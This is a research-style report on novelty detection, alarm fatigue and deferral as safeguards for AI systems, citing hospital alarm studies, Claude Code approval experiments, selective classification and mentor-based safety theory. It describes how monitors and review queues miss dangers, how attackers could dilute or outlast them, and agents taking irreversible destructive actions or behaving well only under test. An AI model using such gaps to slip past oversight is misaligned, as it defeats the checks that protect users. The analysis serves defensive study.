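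Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded. To illustrate the effect on care, they cite a patient's death in 2010 after repeated low-heart-rate alarms that no one on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators named alarm fatigue as a contributing cause. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reports that up to 85–99% of intensive care alarms are false or unimportant, and that staff may respond late or not at all.

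The pandemic study's sepsis model, made by the software company Epic, performed far worse in an external test than Epic had reported. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked its scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The AUROC was 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), of which 843 (12%) were sepsis cases, and missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already given timely antibiotics.

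Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, so the model learned partly to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs at other hospitals ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

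Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It was clearly better than the first version, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But at thresholds that caught 60% of cases, its precision was only 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. The health system with the highest AUROC, 0.92, had a precision of 20%, while one with an AUROC of 0.85 had a precision of 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common among the latter's patients.

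Those figures count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. A nurse who receives an alert wants to know whether the patient will develop sepsis soon. Only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours.

### Approval fatigue in AI oversight

The hospital studies measured the number and accuracy of alarms much more thoroughly than their effect on staff. Their findings may also not apply to AI oversight, because someone who reads flagged conversations can work through a queue and has no patient to look after in the meantime.

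Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve each command that its settings do not already allow, and users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and a research company recorded whether the tester approved it.

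Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline is consistent with fatigue, but testers who approve everything quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, which could explain part of it. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused only six commands that it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

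Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes could not damage anything of their own, which may have made them less careful. Outside the experiment, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. People evidently still exercise judgement over plans, perhaps because plans come up less often or involve choices they care about.

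None of these studies varied the false alarm rate alone, so they do not show how low it must be for people to stay attentive. The testers also differed from professional reviewers, who receive only flagged cases and have no other task to finish. If reviewers did no better than the testers, they would recognise about seven of the 50 dangerous conversations that the detector catches each day.

### What the remedies cost in missed cases

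The most common remedy is staged review, in which a check that needs little computation runs on every input, and one that needs more runs only on the inputs the first flags. In Anthropic's weapons-related system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores to make the final decision. This takes about a fortieth of the computation that a single large classifier needed.

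Later stages can remove false alarms but cannot recover anything an earlier stage let through. The auto mode classifier shows the trade-off. Its first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision, and its second reasons about the flagged actions before deciding. Anthropic gives these rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Synthetic data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
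| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. The miss rates come from only 52 real dangerous actions, so the true rate for the two stages combined could plausibly be between 8% and 30%.

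It may be higher still for vague requests. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a separate test with 128 scenarios, which varied in how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. Another Claude model labeled the actions, with some human checking, so the labels may contain errors. Some of the misses occurred because auto mode allows certain actions without a check, such as edits to files in the user's project. Of the 253 actions, 93 never reached the classifier. The classifier missed 70% of the dangerous actions that did.

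Grouping related alarms can save a lot of work, because a few sources often produce most of them. One patient accounted for 45% of the heart-rhythm alarms that the nurse scientists judged, mainly because the monitor could not pick up that patient's weak signal on most of its leads. Another patient's monitor raised 211 alarms an hour for six days because the patient had a known irregular heartbeat with a rate just above the alarm limit of 130, and no one had adjusted the settings. Raising the limit to 150 would have stopped many of these alarms, but the monitor would then not have sounded if a new problem had raised the rate to 145.

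Silencing repeated alerts can also hide real problems. Wong, Currey and colleagues calculated that suppressing further sepsis alerts for eight hours after each one would greatly reduce their number, but precision stayed low, and a patient who deteriorated during those hours would not trigger a second alert. Similarly, a reviewer of flagged conversations might read one example from each group of similar flags. If a group contains one dangerous conversation and 199 harmless ones, the reviewer has a 0.5% chance of picking the dangerous one. An attacker could lower that chance by sending more harmless conversations in the same style.

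Adding harmless anomalies to the reference data removed most of MOOD's false alarms on Swahili without lowering average recall. However, Feng and colleagues measured recall on their original misbehaviour sets and did not test misbehaviour in Swahili. Once the detector treats Swahili as familiar, it may also accept an unknown number of harmful Swahili conversations that it would previously have flagged for their language.

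A review budget limits how many flags people examine each day. If reviewers can read 500 of the 1,050 daily flags in the example, and the scores do not rank the dangerous ones higher, they will find about 24 of the 50 dangerous ones. After the software update adds 20,000 false alarms, they will find about one. The budget keeps the reviewers' workload manageable during a surge of alarms, but it also causes the most misses then, when the system is receiving kinds of input that are new to it.

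Operators can hardly measure these misses by reading random unflagged conversations. If 10 million conversations included 50 undetected dangerous ones, someone reading 500 a day would find one about every 400 days. Planting known dangerous cases, as Anthropic did with its testers, is much faster, but it only measures misses for the kinds of danger someone thought to plant.

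## What should a system do once an input has been flagged?

A flag makes a system safer only if the action that follows is better than the output it replaces. The system can abstain, switch to a simpler controller, halt or ask a person. Each response depends on an assumption that may fail on the inputs that trigger it.

| Response | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | The cat-or-dog classifier gives no label | The user can do without the answer or get it elsewhere |
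| Switch to a simpler controller | A drone drops its learned flight plan and hovers | The fallback is safe from the drone's present position |
| Halt | A warehouse robot stops moving | Standing still is safe |
| Ask a person | An assistant passes a question about a newborn's dose to a pharmacist | The person answers in time and knows better |

A simple fallback controller is easier to test than a neural network, but it may depend on the same faulty input. If fog has obscured a car's camera, a fallback that steers by that camera won't help. The system also has to switch early enough for the fallback to work, since even perfect brakes can't stop a fast car ten metres from a wall.

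Time matters even more when a person has to take over. At 108 km/h a car covers 30 metres a second. Suppose its detector gives the driver five seconds' warning, and the driver needs three to look up and understand the scene. That leaves two seconds, or 60 metres, for the manoeuvre. A driver who grabs the wheel before understanding the scene may swerve into a car they haven't noticed.

### Answering fewer inputs to make fewer errors

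A system that may abstain has two measures of performance, its coverage (the share of inputs it answers) and its error rate on those answers. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) measured both for a CIFAR-10 classifier on 10,000 familiar photographs. The classifier answered the photographs on which its class probabilities had the lowest entropy.

| Coverage | Answers | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
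| 100% | 10,000 | 708 | 7.1% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 281 | 3.1% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 98 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 8 | 0.2% |

Each further gain in accuracy requires a larger cut in coverage. Withholding the first 1,000 answers removes 427 errors and 573 correct labels, or 1.3 correct labels per error. Lowering coverage from 80% to 50% removes 90 errors and 2,910 correct labels, or 32 per error.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare such results with a perfect ranking, which would withhold every wrong answer before any right one. If a classifier is right on a share *a* of all inputs and answers a share *c*, its best possible accuracy on the inputs it answers is 1 when *c* ≤ *a* and *a*/*c* otherwise. Gogulapati's classifier was right on 92.9% of the photographs, so with a perfect ranking it could have answered 90% of them with no errors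 instead of 281. Rescaling the confidence scores to match the true accuracy does not help if it leaves the ranking unchanged. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, ensembles came closest to the perfect ranking because averaging several networks changes the ranking.

Gogulapati tested a distance score of the kind that novelty detectors use, measuring how far each photograph's features lay from the average for its predicted class. The score was worse than entropy at separating errors from correct labels, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.92. The experiment used only one training run. It included no unfamiliar images, so the result applies only to ordinary mistakes.

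Comparisons between systems can mislead if they ignore coverage, the share of questions each system answers. Suppose one assistant answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 45 right, while another answers 90 and gets 76 right. The first has higher accuracy, 90% against 84%, but the second might have got 48 right if it had answered only the 50 questions it was most confident about. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore recommends comparing error rates at the same coverage.

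Abstention becomes less effective as inputs move further from the training data, which is where operators need it most. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested small language models that pick out names in financial text. On familiar text, answering only the 40% of sentences with the highest confidence scores cut the share containing an error from 34.3% to under 2%. On somewhat different text, abstaining cut that share from 58.8% to between 15% and 25%, but only when the models answered a small share of sentences. On the least familiar text, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no confidence score could identify a usefully large group of correct ones. Rabanser and Papernot likewise found that confidence rankings fall further short of a perfect ranking as images shift further from the training data.

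An operator can set the threshold with a statistical guarantee, but the guarantee covers only data from the same source as the calibration data. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, set thresholds this way for language models that choose among fixed options. They aimed for an error rate of at most 10% on answered inputs, with 90% confidence. On shifted data, the error rate exceeded that limit in three to five of 27 tests when they used a learned score combining several signs of uncertainty, and in five to 15 when they used the top probability alone. At 90% confidence, up to about three failures would be unsurprising even without a shift, so the learned score held up fairly well. But Saeed and colleagues note that no such guarantee is possible for shifts nobody has seen.

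They also tried a milder response to novelty than abstaining. The model did not always get inputs far from familiar data wrong, so they left distance out of the error score and instead held distant inputs to a stricter confidence threshold. The stricter threshold made little difference to the results.

### Deciding when to ask

Asking a person makes sense only if the person is likely to do better. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the rule that a system should defer when

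its own expected loss > the expert's expected loss + the cost of asking

Suppose a mistake costs $100, asking an expert costs $2, and the system has a 5% chance of being wrong. The expected cost of acting alone is $5. If the expert is wrong 1% of the time, the expected cost of asking is $1 + $2 = $3, so the system should ask. If the expert is wrong 4% of the time, it is $4 + $2 = $6, so the system should act alone. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) also concludes that uncertainty about the agent alone cannot settle whether to seek help. An unfamiliar input may be just as unfamiliar to the expert. Asking gained little in Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, where testers approved most of the dangerous commands. Asking also costs more when the reviewer is overloaded.

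An agent that acts in many steps must also decide how long to wait before asking for help. Taking another step may reveal whether it needs any, but that step could be irreversible. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action also limits which corrections are possible later, so its downside includes everything that follows from it.

Relying on an agent to notice and repair its own mistakes is a poor fallback. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 2,518 agent runs. In software engineering, agents recovered from their first mistake 76% of the time, whether or not they had noticed it. In computer-use tasks, they recovered 18% of the time when they had noticed it and 16% when they had not. Of the unsafe actions, such as overwriting files or destroying databases, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged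 no risk. A safeguard against such actions has to intervene before the agent acts, without waiting for it to express doubt.

### Learning when to hand over control

An agent might learn a better rule for when to ask for help than a fixed threshold. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark to test this in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. A novice that has mastered easy tasks meets harder or different ones. At every step, a coordination rule decides whether the novice or an expert acts, so control can also return to the novice. Each step by the expert subtracts a set penalty from the score, and the researchers averaged over a range of penalties.

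The designer of the rule has no access to the expert or the new tasks beforehand, so Danesh and colleagues chose the thresholds by simulating the handover on the old tasks. A deliberately undertrained agent stood in for the novice, and the real novice stood in for the expert.

None of the 23 methods was best in more than three environments. Asking the expert at random, with a well-chosen probability, beat more elaborate methods in several. Rules based on the novice's confidence in its action clearly outperformed a novelty detector in 10 of the 19 environments. To measure the room for improvement, the researchers trained a rule with full access to the expert and the new tasks. This rule did substantially better in 10 environments, so a threshold on a single score is probably too crude for deciding whether the novice or the expert should act.

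The experts were programs that took over instantly and had no lapses in attention, so the results provide some evidence about when to ask for help but cannot show how well a distracted driver or a tired operator would respond.

### Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help

Weighing the cost of errors against the cost of asking works for mistakes that someone can put right. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider mistakes that nobody can repair, such as a serious medical error or the crash of a robotic vehicle. At each of *T* steps, the agent receives an input *x*ₜ and either chooses an action *y*ₜ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff *μ*ₜ(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product

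*μ*₁(*x*₁, *y*₁) × *μ*₂(*x*₂, *y*₂) × … × *μ*_T(*x*_T, *y*_T)

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality we find out only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

Most learning theory aims for an average error that approaches zero, which is not enough when a single error can be fatal. If an agent runs a 1% risk of a fatal error at each of 10,000 steps, its chance of survival is 0.99 to the power 10,000, or about 10⁻⁴⁴. Over a million steps at 0.1% risk each, the average risk is ten times lower, but the risks add up to 1,000 instead of 100, so survival is even less likely. The total risk has to approach zero, so the risk per step must fall faster than the number of steps grows. At a risk of one in a billion per step, a million steps carry a total risk of 0.1%.

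To learn from the mentor without trying dangerous actions, the agent must be able to apply advice about one input to another. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalisation. If π(*x*) is the mentor's action for input *x*, then for any two inputs *x* and *x*′,

|*μ*ₜ(*x*, π(*x*)) − *μ*ₜ(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L* ‖*x* − *x*′‖

The left side is the change in safety from doing in *x* what the mentor would do in *x*′. The right side is the distance between the two inputs times a constant *L*. If *L* is 2 and the inputs are 0.01 apart, using the mentor's action from *x*′ in *x* changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.02.

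The first theorem shows that, even with this assumption, an agent's regret approaches 1 in the worst case if the share of steps on which it asks the mentor falls to zero as runs get longer. In that case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and advice about one section doesn't help with any other. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, *L* is 1, and the agent asks for advice 1,000 times in a million steps. It gets no advice about at least 9,000 sections, so it can only guess there. It chooses wrongly on about 450,000 steps, each with an average risk of 0.000025. Those risks add up to about 11, so the agent's chance of survival is roughly one in 77,000.

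The second theorem shows that both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approach zero as *T* grows, if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Either the class must have a finite VC dimension and the inputs must not concentrate too heavily in any small region, or the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force on a good learner.

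The algorithm combines two rules. Under the first, it keeps a weight for each candidate policy, occasionally asks the mentor at random times, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer. Under the second, before acting on a policy, it finds the most similar earlier input for which the mentor took the proposed action, and asks the mentor if that input is too far from the current one. The second rule is in effect a nearest-neighbour novelty detector for each action.

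The random questions limit how often the agent departs from the mentor's choice, and the distance rule limits the harm from each departure. If there are 1,000 departures, the distance limit is one millionth and *L* is 1, the total added risk is at most 0.001. Risk still accumulates within a run, so the agent has to start with a stricter distance limit when the planned run is longer.

All this measures the agent's performance relative to its mentor's, so if the mentor has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent with no regret may have the same chance.

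### Actions that change what comes next

The comparison in the 2024 model gives agent and mentor the same inputs, so it does not count the harm of ending up in a worse situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments where actions determine later states, sometimes irreversibly. It illustrates the difficulty with an agent that must choose between two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. However capable the agent is, it cannot work out which action to take unless a mentor tells it.

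Their measure compares the agent's total reward with the mentor's when each runs separately from the same start. This makes an average loss near zero a meaningful goal, because a single irreversible mistake lowers reward at every later step and so raises the average loss. If the measure compared the two only from the agent's current state, an agent permanently stuck with low reward would look perfect, because nothing it could do from there would be better.

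The new theorem shows that the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks can approach zero, even with infinitely many possible states. Local generalisation now applies to the probabilities of the next state. The proof builds on the earlier result. One irreversible departure from the mentor's path can reduce the reward by at most about *T*, so the expected loss is at most about *T* times the total risk of such departures. Compounding error has the same structure, but here the total risk shrinks towards zero.

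The guarantee may take effect very slowly. For states with *n* dimensions, the limit on the share of steps spent asking falls roughly as *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)), where *T* is the number of steps. Ignoring constant factors, the limit after a million steps is 3% with one dimension and 53% with ten. Reaching 3% with ten dimensions would take 10³³ steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded examples could greatly reduce the need to ask.

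They also acknowledge that the algorithm must measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect OOD detector. In their example, one spot on an X-ray is 3 mm wide and another is 3.1 mm. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a suitable distance measure would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent must also observe everything relevant about its state, which it can't do if, for example, its input doesn't show whether a database is live or a practice copy.

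### Agents that assume the worst

A Bayesian agent can act cautiously without a measure of distance. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns a probability to every world-model it considers possible and updates these probabilities as it learns. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. Suppose four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and only the third predicts that a new action will end in disaster. With β at 85%, the agent considers only the first two models and may take the action, but with β at 95%, it also considers the third and avoids the action.

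Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to a mentor when the mentor might earn clearly more reward than the agent's own cautious plan would, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero. They proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring approaches zero.

Their safety theorem concerns any event *E* that has never happened and that a program could recognise within set limits of time and memory. The designers do not have to describe *E* or even think of it. Consider a model that matches the true world exactly until *E* occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can count against this model before *E* occurs. If β is high enough, the model therefore stays in the set, and any plan that causes *E* has a worst-case value of zero. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause *E* is at most

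(1 − β) / (*c* × *w*)

where *w* is the initial probability of the true model, and *c* is the initial probability of its doomed twin divided by *w*. If *w* is 1% and *c* is 0.1%, keeping this risk below 1% requires a β of 99.99999%.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler version. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model allows for a reward of −*L*, for some large *L*. An agent used to good rewards therefore risks a large loss for a small gain when it tries something new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. With *L* = 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −999 forever is enough to trigger the handover, even if the agent expects the highest reward otherwise.

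Neither agent is practical. Cohen and Hutter's is tractable only for very simple sets of models, and no computer could run Ebtekar and Cohen's exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen list further problems with theirs. It treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may never achieve something that its mentors could not. It might also build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor who takes over later may be unable to stop that successor. More generally, a mentor inherits whatever situation the agent's earlier actions have created.

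### When stopping is itself harmful

In these models, the mentor acts in the same step that the agent asks for help, so nothing goes wrong while the agent waits. Real tasks often can't be paused safely. A surgical robot that halts just after cutting an artery leaves the patient bleeding. A coding agent that stops halfway through converting a company's customer records may leave them unreadable by both the old software and the new.

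For changes to data, the usual remedy is to make the whole sequence reversible. Databases group changes into transactions, which take effect either completely or not at all, so if one is interrupted, the database returns to its earlier state. A sent email or an incision can't be undone this way, but designers can move the checks ahead of the first irreversible step. A coding agent can try the conversion on a copy, and a surgical team can decide before the first cut whether the patient's anatomy is too unusual for the robot.

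If a flag comes partway through a task, the system may need to carry on to the next safe stopping point. A car can pull over to the hard shoulder instead of braking in the fast lane, and a surgical robot can clamp the artery before waiting for a surgeon. The best response depends on the stage of the task as well as on the score. Suppose a flag means that continuing carries a 5% chance of 100 units of harm, or 5 units on average. Before the operation begins, halting only causes a delay, which might count as 1 unit, so the robot should halt. Midway, halting might cause 30 units of harm, so it is better to continue to the next stopping point.

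Carrying on is safe only if the system can still perform those few steps, so it is better to give them to a simple controller that designers have tested from every stage of the task. Whoever then takes over needs to know which steps are complete and what the system assumed. *Designing for Doubt* describes an agent that makes an unchecked assumption at its second step and builds every later step on it. A surgeon or engineer who receives only the latest camera image or error message could easily make the same mistake.

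## Can novelty detection replace testing in novel situations?

Developers cannot test a system in every situation it will meet, and novelty detection seems to offer a way around this. Developers would show that the system behaves well throughout its tested regime, and that a detector catches every input outside that regime and passes it to a safe fallback. They would not need to know how the system behaves in novel situations, because it would never act in them.

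The developers of the pharmacists' assistant, for example, could test it thoroughly on adult doses and send every other question to a pharmacist. They would not have to test it on doses for newborns or on a drug released last week. A perfect detector would even protect against a model that behaves well only in tests, as long as the detector also responded to whatever clue the model uses to recognise a test.

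### Three sources of harm

No real detector is perfect, so the proposal depends on how much harm remains. Suppose a share *u* of inputs is untested. The detector misses a share *m* of these and wrongly flags a share *a* of the tested inputs. The risk of harm per input is then

risk = (1 − *u*)(1 − *a*) *h*_tested + *u* *m* *h*_missed + [(1 − *u*)*a* + *u*(1 − *m*)] *h*_fallback

where each *h* is the chance of harm in that situation. The first term covers tested inputs that the system answers, the second covers untested inputs that the detector misses, and the third covers all flagged inputs, which go to the fallback.

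Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is untested, the detector misses 30% of those, and 1% of the missed inputs lead to harm. The second term is then 0.001 × 0.3 × 0.01, or 3 harms per million inputs. For the other two terms, suppose that 1 in a million answers to tested inputs leads to harm, as does 1 in 10,000 uses of the fallback. The table gives harms per million inputs.

| | Tested inputs | Missed untested inputs | Fallback | Total |
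|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 11.0 |
| Miss rate 30%, false alarm rate 1% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| Miss rate 15%, false alarm rate 5% | 0.9 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 7.5 |

The detector in the second row more than halves the harm. The detector in the third row misses fewer untested inputs but results in more harm overall, because it sends about 50,000 tested inputs per million to a fallback that is riskier than the system. If the fallback tends to fail on the inputs that trigger it, the third term is even larger.

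An operator can measure the false alarm rate and count the flags, but cannot work out the miss rate from these two figures. The detector in the second row flags 1.07% of all inputs. It would flag the same share if about 7.7 inputs in 1,000 were untested and it missed 90% of them. The missed inputs would then cause 69 harms per million instead of 3.

The 1% chance of harm on missed inputs is also a guess. It describes how the system behaves in untested situations, and the proposal was supposed to remove the need to know that. Developers can avoid the guess by assuming that every missed input causes harm, but the detector's miss rate would then have to be 0.3% to keep the second term at 3 per million.

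### Measuring the miss rate

A novelty detector needs the same kind of testing it was meant to replace, because developers can measure its miss rate only on novel situations that someone has already found or built.

Testing a detector also takes many novel cases. If a detector misses 1% of novel cases, its chance of catching *n* independent cases in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 novel cases, and the detector must catch them all. If it misses one, the developer needs 473 cases in total. Showing that the rate is below 0.3% takes about 1,000 cases without a miss.

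The same arithmetic applies to testing the system directly. If the system handles 300 independent novel cases without harm, the developer can conclude with the same confidence that it causes harm in fewer than 1% of such cases. Testing the detector doesn't reduce the number of novel cases needed, but each one can take much less work, because the developer only has to present the input and check for a flag. Testing a car's behaviour, by contrast, might mean simulating or staging a near-collision and then judging whether the car did the right thing.

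The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same source as the novel inputs the system will later receive. Three hundred photographs of fur seals are closer to one novel case than to 300. Developers cannot sample future novel situations at random because they have no list of them. They have past incidents and whatever they can imagine, and if they can imagine a situation well enough to test the detector on it, they can often test the system on it too.

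In 1953 I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating how often new kinds of things will appear. If people sort 100,000 randomly chosen inputs by kind and 50 kinds occur only once, the chance that the next input belongs to a kind not in the sample is about 50 in 100,000. This gives a rough value for *u*, but doesn't show what the new kinds are or whether the detector will catch them.

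A trial in real use includes novel situations in the right proportions, and nobody has to decide which inputs were novel. If the system, detector and fallback together handle a million randomly chosen real inputs without harm, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the overall risk of harm is below 3 per million inputs. But someone has to notice every harm, users bear the risk during the trial, and the result may no longer hold once the inputs change. The trial also tests the system in novel situations, so it does not replace such testing.

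Sampling of any kind is a poor guide if someone is trying to get past the detector. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) points out that malicious users have reason to choose novel strategies, because familiar ones are easier to identify and prevent. Even if the detector's miss rate is 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and can then reuse the method that worked.

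### Is novelty easier to recognise than to handle?

A defender of the proposal can reply that recognising a novel situation is easier than behaving well in it, so developers may reasonably trust a detector after less testing. A driver abroad can tell that a road sign is unfamiliar without knowing what it means. The pharmacists' assistant needs only the patient's age to recognise that a question concerns a newborn, but answering correctly requires knowledge of how newborns process the drug.

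This is convincing when designers can state the boundary in advance. If a rule passes on every question about a patient under 18, they could test it with a few hundred phrasings of such questions. But the rule works because someone thought of age, and it would not catch a question about an adult whose medicine the manufacturer has just reformulated at twice the strength.

The evidence is mixed when nobody has stated the boundary. Image detectors caught nearly all the photographs of plants, for which the classifier had no correct label, so detection was clearly easier than classification there. With lookalikes, the two tasks require much the same knowledge. A system has to know quite a lot about fish to notice that a Denison barb is not an electric ray. In MOOD, learning to judge misbehaviour worked better than detecting novelty, since guard models trained on six of the new kinds of misbehaviour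 caught more of the seventh, on average, than the original guard did with both novelty detectors. The mathematical guarantees don't resolve this, because they hold only if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are suitably separated or meet other conditions that operators can rarely check.

Li and colleagues reject the usual way of building detectors, calling the use of classifiers trained only on familiar data "a wholly misspecified enterprise". They argue that such a classifier has no reason to learn what sets new kinds of input apart, not that novelty is inherently hard to recognise. They also contrast the popularity of detecting shifted inputs with the alternative of building models that cope with them. Their criticism leaves open that recognition is the easier task in principle, but it counts against relying on existing detectors for that advantage, especially as they found that the features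 best suited to detecting one kind of novelty made detection of other kinds worse.

### Evidence from held-out failures

Developers can also imitate unforeseen failures by hiding known ones from the detector, as Feng and colleagues did in MOOD. This gives some evidence about failures nobody has thought of, but less than the size of the test suggests.

MOOD has 10,235 conversations covering seven new kinds of misbehaviour, but for estimating how well a detector handles another new kind, the sample size is closer to seven. A detector that misses 35% of all kinds still has a 5% chance of catching all seven if they are picked at random. So even a detector that caught all seven could still miss about a third of new kinds. This estimate holds only if the seven were a random sample, and they were failures that researchers already knew about.

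Held-out tests are more useful for showing that a detector is inadequate than for showing that it is adequate, because a favourable result is harder to interpret. The combined monitor missed nearly all the conversations in three of the seven sets, which is enough to reject it as a substitute for testing.

The evidence also goes out of date. Feng and colleagues explain that if they had searched for failures new to existing guard models, developers would probably have trained the next generation of guards on those failures. They avoided this by training their own guards on restricted data. A production monitor is valuable partly because it has been trained on every failure known so far, so a developer can't restrict its training data in the same way. Each new check therefore requires new kinds of failure, and Feng and colleagues describe finding several of these as a significant research undertaking.

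### Testing what the detector flags

A more modest version of the proposal uses detection to guide testing. When the detector flags an input, the fallback handles it, and developers then test the system on that situation and variations of it. If the system does well, developers add the situation to the tested regime and the detector stops flagging it. If not, they fix the system or leave such inputs to the fallback. This directs testing to situations that arise in use, and over time fewer inputs go to the fallback.

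Novelty detection does more to reduce the harm from missed inputs when the detector's misses are random than when they are systematic. In the earlier example, 1,000 inputs per million were untested and the detector missed 30% of them. If each untested input has an independent 30% chance of being missed, the detector has a 99.8% chance of flagging a kind of situation at least once in five occurrences. Developers would soon learn of nearly every kind.

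Suppose instead that the detector always flags some kinds and never flags others, and that the kinds it never flags make up 30% of untested inputs. Developers can test all the flagged kinds, leaving 300 untested inputs per million. But the detector never flagged these 300, so they still cause 3 harms per million. If no new kinds appear, the detector's miss rate on untested inputs is now 100%.

The results for images and conversations suggest that many misses are systematic. One image detector missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, and the MOOD monitor caught less than 1% of the insecure code. To find such cases, developers need sources independent of the detector, such as complaints, incident reports and deliberate searches for weaknesses. Novelty detection also will not flag dangers that look familiar, such as a routine command sent to a live database, so it will not lead developers to test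 them.

Before developers switch off a flag for a new kind of input, they need to test how the assistant responds to dangerous requests of that kind. If they only add harmless examples to the detector's reference data, as Feng and colleagues did with Swahili, the detector will accept a wider range of inputs while the tested regime stays almost the same.

A flag also doesn't show how the system would have behaved. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 inputs and the fallback handles them all safely. Without the detector, the system might have failed on 10 of them or on 900. The record of flags would be the same, but the operator might prefer to raise the threshold for flagging in the first case and redesign the system in the second.

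One remedy is to have the system answer the flagged input without acting on the answer, so that a reviewer can judge it later. This works well for a label or a single reply, but for an agent it shows only the next step. Later inputs depend on what the agent does, so seeing the rest of the run requires a simulation. The results also cover only flagged inputs. The system may behave better on novel inputs that the detector misses, because they are closer to familiar inputs, or worse, because it is confidently wrong about them.

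### Detection as one layer of protection

Researchers who favour novelty detection mostly propose it as an addition to testing. Hendrycks and colleagues expect operators of powerful AI systems to need the kind of caution found at nuclear power plants and on aircraft carriers. They call anomaly detectors a crucial tool for these operators because detectors can warn people and trigger a fail-safe policy. In the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks went further, calling anomaly detection indispensable for reducing existential risks, including those from deceptive AI systems.

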